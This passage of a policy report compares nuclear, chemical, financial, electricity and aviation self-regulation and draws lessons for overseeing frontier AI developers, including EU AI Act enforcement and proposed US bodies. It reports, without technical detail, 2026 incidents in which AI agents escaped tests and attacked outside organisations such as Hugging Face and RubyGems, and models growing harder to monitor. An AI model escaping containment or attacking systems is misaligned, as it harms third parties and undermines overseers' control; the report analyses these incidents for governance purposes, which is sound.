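The NRC normally leaves it to INPO to get utilities to correct the weaknesses INPO finds. The NRC intervenes only over significant safety problems, when it has no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties. If an INPO evaluation leads a utility to discover that it has broken an NRC rule, the NRC treats the utility as having found the breach itself, which usually counts in the utility's favour. This works as a mild safe harbour, giving utilities less reason to hide things from INPO's evaluators.

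The NRC also checks INPO's work. Its staff can observe evaluations several times a year, with the utility's consent, and it nominates some voting members of the accrediting board. A utility can comply with the NRC's training rule through INPO's accreditation, but the NRC still examines reactor operators itself before licensing them.

The secrecy has been controversial. An advocacy group sued to obtain INPO's reports from the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. As a result, outsiders can't easily judge how strict INPO is. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

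The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its influence in the hardest cases. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, called meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, and it worked only once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. Utilities took INPO more seriously after that.

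### Has INPO made plants safer?

American reactors have improved. A year after Three Mile Island they ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal. These figures measure output, but they have some bearing on safety because an unexpected shutdown strains the plant's safety systems and its operators.

More direct measures exist for the period since 2000. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, Michael King (2026) reports that accident precursors fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. A precursor is an event or equipment failure that leaves a plant measurably closer to an accident. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their early-2000s level. Serious inspection findings have been about 70% less frequent since 2015 than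 before, but King attributes much of the drop to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and some of it to changes in how the NRC scores security problems.

It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and from the late 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Devanney thinks much of the higher output in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an overbuilt industry, though he also gives INPO a good deal of credit. Utilities also have their own reasons to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly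 $10 million.

The same article cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can only partly make up for the missing comparison group, because its results depend on what the modellers assume would have happened without INPO.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheard before Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it on their visits. INPO probably made plants safer overall, because it spread lessons that had previously stayed at one site and got chief executives to pay attention, but nobody can reliably quantify the effect.

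### The shared-fate argument

The usual explanation for INPO's success is that the utilities depend on each other's safety. Morris said that "we sink or swim together", and Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A serious accident at one plant may turn the public against all the utilities, so each company has a selfish reason to find the worst performer and make it improve.

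Federal law also ties reactor owners together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, with a maximum that is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were in effect insuring each other.

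The common claim that one accident could close every nuclear plant overstates what happened in the United States, but is closer to what happened in Japan and Germany. After Three Mile Island, the NRC temporarily shut reactors of the same make, but most others kept running. The industry mainly suffered from new rules, higher costs and three decades with almost no expansion. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its own permanently.

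Peer review depended on the utilities not being rivals, as well as on their shared fate. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility in Ohio couldn't win customers when a plant in Pennsylvania shut down. A utility could show a visiting engineer how its control room worked without giving away anything of commercial value. The plants were also similar enough to compare, and a utility could usually pass the cost of INPO on to its customers.

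### The chemical industry without an enforcer

American chemical companies also had a collective reputation to protect after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required all members to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing pollution but not to achieve any particular reduction. Companies assessed their own progress with no requirement for an outside check, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

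King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that factories must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each facility they then calculated

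relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

where the expected figure came from other facilities of similar size in the same branch of the industry that year. A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than its peers. The researchers standardised these scores, averaged them for each company and measured how they changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large and well-known ones. Members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the main models, but it disappeared in models that compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during the study, so those models had little data from which to estimate the programme's effect. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported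 their emissions more carefully. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company in Responsible Care could have reported real progress every year and credited the programme, even though companies outside it were doing at least as well. INPO's supporters also have difficulty showing that its members improved because of it, and they have no non-members to compare with.

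King and Lenox say the contrast with INPO arises because there are fewer utilities, they compete less with one another, and they are regulated by the NRC, which King and Lenox call, after Rees, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation needs informed outsiders to administer penalties. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which he wrote for Tuck School of Business, that his research with Lenox helped to improve the programme.

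### Offshore drilling's copy of INPO

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. The presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO to supplement government regulation. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby. API had written many of the industry's safety standards while opposing stricter federal rules. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

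API went ahead anyway, and in March 2011 its board endorsed plans for a Center for Offshore Safety, as Nick Snow reported in *API board approve industry offshore safety center*. The centre took INPO as one of its models and relied on outside auditors, but API's standards and certification arm would run it, with separate funding, according to Hydro International's *API Blessing for Safety Centre*.

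Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* (2016) said that the industry still needed an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role, and that the centre could become one if it separated from API. The report also suggested compulsory membership for companies working in the Gulf. The centre's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that he would love every company to join, but that everyone had been able to use the centre's tools. Access to tools leaves out much of what INPO does, since a company can download a safety guide without letting anyone inspect its rigs.

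Even an independent centre would have found the work harder than INPO did. Drilling companies range from global giants to small independents and use many different technologies. The regulator at the time warned that companies might not want rivals to see confidential information during inspections. Companies also feared that joint safety work could lead to antitrust claims. AI developers would face similar problems.

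### Nuclear start-ups in 2026

Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and it is unclear how many will join INPO. Nine were taking part in an Energy Department pilot programme that aimed to have reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. In April Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps within the year. Three others said they might join, two replied without saying whether they would, and two did not respond.

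These companies have some good reasons to wait. Several have only designs, so they have no operations to inspect, and INPO developed its methods around much larger reactors. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet understand how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. But Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said newcomers question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit. Devanney complains that the big utilities control INPO and have little interest in welcoming competitors, and a start-up could reasonably share that suspicion.

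In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. It had received an NRC construction permit in March and started building in April, according to its *CEO Statement* (2026). INPO states that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously.

Every company that holds a federal licence is a member, compared with one in nine in a group of start-ups that mostly did not yet need a licence. The two groups differ in other ways, and a few more start-ups will probably join as they get closer to producing power. But the shared-fate argument already applies to them, since an accident at an experimental reactor could damage the whole industry. Most still have not joined, so licences and insurance seem to be much of the reason companies become members.

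The NRC, meanwhile, is cutting its inspections. On 25 March its commissioners voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But an NRC employee quoted in Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* said that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The cuts affect existing plants, all of which INPO evaluates, so they may do little immediate harm. However, INPO's success depends partly on the NRC's oversight, so the NRC risks weakening INPO if it uses that success as a reason to withdraw.

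### Would AI developers police each other?

AI developers bear only some of the consequences of each other's failures. In October, the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that every AI company disclose incidents immediately. Most of the bills in Congress would also cover the whole industry. But a developer can also gain customers from a rival's failure, because a business that no longer trusts OpenAI's agents can switch to Anthropic's or Google's. All three companies had incidents in 2026, which reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

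A much worse accident might lead a government to halt all frontier development, which would hurt every developer in that country. Companies that expect this have a reason to cooperate now. However, the utilities founded INPO after their accident, when the danger was obvious to everyone. A national halt would also leave foreign competitors free to continue, so a company may worry more about falling behind them than about a rival's carelessness.

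Competition makes the visits difficult. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn about unreleased models and training methods worth billions of dollars, and might work for OpenAI a year later. Reviews would have to concentrate on how companies contain and monitor their models and avoid how they build them. Permanent staff would have to carry out most of the reviews, under strict limits on moving to a competitor.

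The small number of developers both helps and hinders peer review. Six chief executives can hardly ignore each other, and they could meet at short notice. But anonymity is hard to keep among so few companies, and reviewers might go easy on a competitor if they knew its staff would inspect them a few months later. With 26 utilities, INPO could avoid pairing the same companies repeatedly.

A team of 20 spending six weeks a year at each of six developers would do 720 person-weeks of work, equivalent to about 15 full-time staff, so cost is not a serious obstacle. INPO's visits are half as frequent, but annual visits seem the minimum for companies that replace their main models every few months.

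The developers also have no agreed measure of good operation. Nuclear plants can compare unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses, but raw counts of AI incidents are misleading, and the federal guidance left a common severity scale for later. However, INPO's inspectors rely heavily on judgement, and AI reviewers could do the same. They could ask who has the authority to stop a test when an alarm sounds, and check the records of what happened after the last few alarms. A team visiting OpenAI in early July, for example, could have asked about the alarm of 27 June.

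Reviewers could also run drills, much as INPO watches operators in a simulator. They could have a harmless agent cross a boundary during a routine test and time how long the company took to notice. This would be useful to measure because detection caused most of the delay in the best-documented 2026 cases. At first nobody would know how well a good score predicted fewer incidents, so the reviewers would have to revise their criteria as they learned.

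### What could replace the missing conditions

Insurance could give developers some of the shared interest they lack, but probably only if the law required them to buy it. Utilities need insurance to run a reactor. The biggest technology companies can pay for most losses themselves, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon, and the AI incidents of 2026 caused too little damage for insurers to learn much about the cost of a bad one.

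A government could go further and copy Price-Anderson's pool. Suppose each of six developers had to pay the first $1 billion of any damage its models caused, and all six split the rest equally. If one company's model caused $7 billion of damage, that company would pay $2 billion and the other five $1 billion each. The other five would therefore have a strong reason to inspect that company beforehand. But the careless company would pay less than a third of the damage, which weakens its own reason to be careful. Requiring higher contributions from companies with poor grades would offset this, provided the insurer could see the grades.

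Large customers could also press developers to submit to peer review. A bank, a hospital group or a government department could refuse to buy from any developer that did not. The oil spill commission similarly pointed out that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling on federal property. But customers would want to know the results, and developers would be less open with reviewers if customers could see bad grades. The review body could publish only whether a company was a member in good standing, but that would reassure customers only if the body was prepared to expel members. Otherwise, as the Responsible Care study suggests, membership might be most valuable to the companies with the most to hide.

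A credible threat of regulation is the hardest of the three to do without. Peach Bottom's managers resisted their peers until the NRC closed the plant, and no US agency has comparable authority over an AI developer. Even the White House's October demand had no stated penalty.

Without that threat, a review body could become a way to delay regulation. API's history suggests keeping reviewers separate from anyone who advocates for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum already has the right members, but it has publicly opposed requiring companies to report near misses, so reviewers would need their own board and budget. Lawmakers could also specify in advance when reviewers must report to a public authority. They might require this if a developer left a serious containment problem uncorrected for 60 days, a much shorter period than the more than two years Philadelphia Electric had to correct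 its problems.

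## Enforcing standards through public regulators and supervised private bodies

Among Western authorities, the European Commission comes closest to having the power over frontier AI developers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactor owners. It has held its powers only since August 2026, and by early December it had used only the mildest of them, asking questions.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

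A European Commission guide explains that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can demand documents, evaluate a model, request changes and impose fines.

The procedural rules for evaluating models, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. METR and Redwood Research could not run the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission could demand access to it if the Act covers that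 model.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, breaks the Act's rules, fails to supply correct information, or refuses access to a model.

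The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement, the Commission can order the developer to keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings.

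The European Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act's rules on AI models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, and many of the best evaluators probably have.

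### What American authorities can do

California has much less power, and SB 53 does not let the state withdraw a model. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, for at most $1 million per violation. The grounds include a developer failing to report an incident, making false statements about risk, or breaking its published safety framework. The last ground makes the developer's own promises enforceable, though the developer decides what to promise.

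*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm the company more than these fines, especially if victims were also suing.

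On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company cannot simply ignore such a demand. But the FTC exists to protect consumers and competition, so it is better placed to punish a misleading statement about safety than to decide how a developer should contain an agent.

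### The first test of the European powers

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. By 9 October it had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). That day, its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such incidents.

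The inquiry concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the intrusions by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office wanted more information than these contained, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

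On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. The Commission had therefore opened no proceedings by then and had found neither company in breach of the Act over these attacks.

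The Commission has been more definite about an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act. The Commission evidently thinks that an escape from a test can be reportable, whatever it decides about the summer's attacks.

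### Does the Act reach a test?

The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" does not apply to incidents in which agents escape during tests. He thinks its drafters never foresaw such escapes, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service because it escaped.

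An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a laboratory. It also told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

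On the wording alone, Scannell's argument is good when nobody outside the company had ever used the model. The Act is product legislation, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori pointed out to Soares, and its main concepts concern placing products on a market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system, which fits an accident poorly.

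The Commission may not need to win that argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic sell powerful models in Europe and must give the EU a risk assessment for those models. If a company's tests showed that its agents break out, and its assessment of a related model on sale left this out, the Commission could challenge the assessment rather than the test. That case would be narrower but much easier to defend in court.

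Another difficulty is that the attacks took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, as the companies' lawyers will presumably point out. But the companies answered the information requests after that date, so the Commission could fine either of them for a false or misleading answer.

Even a clear victory might change little if the Commission chose the wrong remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a developer told to restrict a model can say that it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. A group of civil society organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, has urged EU leaders to escalate from evaluations to fines and market removal if necessary. Their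 open letter, which Uuk summarises, also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, since the most demanding duties currently depend on self-declarations.

### How FINRA writes and enforces a rule

In American finance, private bodies do much of this work under the supervision of a public agency. A self-regulatory organisation makes binding rules for its own industry, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. The largest is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which covers the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

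FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a firm that wants to deal with the public has to join. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, a process that Thomas says often takes a few months.

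Making a rule can take much longer. FINRA's main rule on supervision requires firms to have a system for overseeing their staff and business. FINRA put a draft out for comment in May 2008, filed a version with the SEC in 2011, withdrew it, and filed another in June 2013. The SEC approved that version in December 2013, and firms had to comply from December 2014. The SEC took six months to approve the final version, but the whole process took six and a half years. This case was unusually slow because FINRA was merging two older rulebooks at the time.

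In June 2021 FINRA used the rule, along with several others, against the trading app Robinhood. It found that the firm had failed to supervise technology that repeatedly broke down, and had let bots approve customers for options trading with little human oversight. Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, without admitting or denying the findings. A firm that contests a case goes before a hearing panel and can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can also suspend a firm or expel it from the industry.

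One constitutional objection to these powers is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to an unaccountable private body. The usual reply is that FINRA is subordinate to the SEC, which makes the final decision on rules and penalties. But in November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could probably not constitutionally expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. The court blocked the expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it, but did not stop FINRA's other work. An AI body with a similar design could probably fine a developer before a public agency reviewed the fine, but it would need the agency's agreement before shutting the developer down.

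Industry capture is the other long-standing worry. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor ran that market and had not stopped them. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on the predecessor's board, and independent directors must now be a majority. Critics also cite Bernard Madoff, whose fraud went undetected for years at a firm that FINRA oversaw. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving six substantive complaints about him, so his case is better evidence of weak investigation than of a flaw in private regulation.

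### How electricity's standards became binding

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. An alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed, so the utility's operators did not realise what was happening. The outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The electricity industry already had rules that might have prevented the 2003 blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a private body that utilities set up in 1968 after an earlier blackout, published standards for running the grid. FirstEnergy had broken several of them, but compliance was voluntary and NERC could not punish anyone. A joint American and Canadian inquiry recommended making the standards mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them, and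 the first standards became binding in June 2007.

A committee of industry experts drafts each standard. Utilities, large customers, regulators and others then vote on it. It needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no one group can approve a standard alone. NERC's board adopts the approved standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but, unlike the SEC, cannot rewrite the text. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem.

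For example, NERC's board adopted its cybersecurity standards in May 2006. FERC approved them in January 2008 but told NERC to remove wording that let utilities rely on "reasonable business judgment", which could have excused almost any failure to comply. The standards then became binding in stages. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. It withheld the company's name for security reasons, but journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy.

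The process can be quick when the regulator sets a deadline. After gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC delivered it in May, and FERC approved it in November.

At other times the industry has gotten the guidance it preferred instead of a mandatory standard. After a 2011 freeze in Texas knocked out power plants, investigators recommended better protection against the cold, but NERC settled for voluntary guidelines. Ten years later another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A mandatory standard took effect in 2023. FERC could have ordered one after the first freeze, so it shares the blame with NERC, which the industry controls.

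NERC is on firmer constitutional ground than FINRA was in the Alpine case. It must notify FERC of each penalty at least 30 days before the penalty takes effect. FERC can review the penalty on its own initiative or if the company objects.

### How supervision failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Both systems rely on the public agency to recognize when the private body is wrong. In a notorious aviation case, the agency could not do so, although aviation is otherwise a model for much of this field.

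The FAA has long let manufacturers' own engineers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased the most that MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software acted on the reading of a single sensor. False readings set it off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

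At first the FAA kept most of the MAX certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA staff evaluating MCAS did not fully understand it. Boeing had not fully explained the later changes to them, and different FAA teams saw different pieces. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely with better information.

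Lack of independence was a problem inside Boeing as well. The engineers who acted for the FAA were Boeing employees and reported to Boeing managers, who had a schedule to meet. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these engineers.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. The FAA's defenders also point out that manufacturers certified their own work for decades while flying became extremely safe, and that government engineers might not have spotted the flaw either. Congress accepted much of this argument. Its 2020 reforms kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act for it, made it a violation for managers to interfere with those people, and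 restricted delegation of new safety-critical features until the FAA had reviewed them.

An AI regulator could copy that last rule by leaving routine checks to private bodies and examining anything new itself, such as the first model that a developer allows to work unsupervised for weeks. It would still need staff who could understand what they were examining. They would also have to notice when a developer changed a system after approval, because AI developers update their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

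### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

Thomas proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into an AI equivalent of FINRA. Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Forum, and would require every developer above certain thresholds to join, including xAI, which has stayed out. The Forum would write rules on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. Fees from the developers would fund the Forum, so it could offer higher salaries than a government agency can.

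If a new model scored above a set threshold on the Forum's test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. In extreme cases, it could bar a developer from operating. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, and could sue if the Forum did nothing.

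The main advantage of legally requiring developers to belong is that none could get ahead by skipping the tests. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors advanced rapidly. The requirement would also resolve the antitrust problem, since Congress would have authorised the cooperation.

Capture looks like a bigger danger here than in finance. FINRA has thousands of members and none dominates it, whereas an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas acknowledges this danger and wants strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. Thomas also argues that a small membership makes each company easier to watch, and that compliance costs would hardly deter newcomers to an industry in which a single model costs billions. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the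 case in which all the members want the same lenient rule. The Forum's members have already jointly opposed mandatory reporting of near misses. NERC's experience with cold weather suggests that the agency would need the power to order a rule on a subject the industry would rather avoid, and preferably to write the rule itself if the Forum failed to.

The agency would also need to be competent from the start. Thomas would staff it partly from NIST's AI centre, which has some of the right people but has never regulated anyone.

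### Licensed evaluators

Another group of proposals relies on private evaluators competing for business. A California bill, SB 813, would have a state commission license "independent verification organisations". A developer that passed an evaluation would get some protection from lawsuits. Nobody would have to take part, and the commission's main power would be to withdraw an evaluator's licence.

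Competition among private evaluators could produce better tests faster than a single official body would, but it also gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, since a developer can take its business elsewhere. Under one version, which Thomas discusses as "private governance", all the companies an evaluator had approved would lose their legal protection if one member's lapse led the government to decertify the evaluator. The companies would therefore want a strict evaluator. Thomas points out that this pressure disappears if some evaluators have only a few members, and that a government checking whether evaluators' results are valid would end up running many of the same tests itself.

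Evaluators would also face a milder form of the Boeing engineers' difficulty if developers picked and paid them. A public body could instead collect the fees and assign the evaluators, as with some court-appointed experts. That would remove some of the competition that supporters want, but the trade-off seems worthwhile.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House accord promises controls and audits. It does not need action by Congress, but it is easy to abandon. Because it is not a statute, an agency cannot fine a developer merely for breaking it. The government can still stop buying a company's products, and the FTC can act if a company misleads the public about what it has promised. Supporters can fairly say that an auditor admitted voluntarily sees more than one with no access. But a developer has most reason to end the arrangement when an audit goes badly.

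A statute could remove that choice, and developers are trying to influence its contents. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

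Having to go through a court would make it harder for an administration to block a company's model because it disliked the company, and judges can act within days in an emergency. But "imminent" danger could be hard to prove, because the evidence would mostly be in the developer's own logs. Even if an agent had broken out of three tests, it might be impossible to prove that it risked causing a catastrophe in the next week. The EU's emergency power also requires urgency, but the Commission needs only a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the rules.

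The draft's critics are also right to worry about unlicensed evaluators. A licence doesn't guarantee competence, but the government can revoke it if an evaluator approves whatever its client sends. Other bills before Congress, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with parts of the problem. NIST would write guidelines under the Stop Rogue AI Act, but it has no power to enforce them.

| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | What someone could compel |
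|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The Commission can demand access, restrict a model and fine up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53, in force | State offices, mainly through the developer's reports | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | The Frontier Model Forum's staff or outside auditors | The Forum could fine, suspend a model or bar a developer, subject to a federal agency |
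| California's SB 813, as proposed | Licensed private evaluators | Nobody could make a developer join; one that stayed out would forgo legal protection |
| White House accord | Auditors | No statutory penalty; the government could use its buying power |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court could block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of the American proposals was close to becoming law in early December. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. The drafts could change a good deal before the new Congress takes them up.

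### Checking that the repair happened

A fine punishes a company for a failure but does not repair anything. NERC handles repairs separately, through what it calls a mitigation plan:

1. The company describes the violation, its cause and how it will both fix the problem and prevent another one.
2. One of NERC's six regional bodies accepts the plan or sends it back.
3. If the work will take more than three months, the plan must include milestones no more than three months apart.
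4. The company certifies that it has finished and supplies evidence.
5. The regional body checks the evidence before it closes the case.

Someone other than the company decides when the work is finished. The EU's rules partly provide for this. During talks with the AI Office, a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or turns out to have given misleading information. The rules do not set milestones, though the Commission could presumably include them in each decision.

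A good AI plan would have to address the failure and not just the model, for the reason Pandit gives. If OpenAI promised only to retrain the model that attacked Hugging Face, the promise would lose its value once a new model replaced that one. A promise that no agent would reach the internet from a hacking test without a second person's approval would still apply to the new model. A regulator could check compliance by looking at the approval records and trying to get a harmless agent onto the internet without approval. It should check again after a few months, because staff under pressure tend to find ways around a tedious safeguard.

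### When one office takes reports and issues fines

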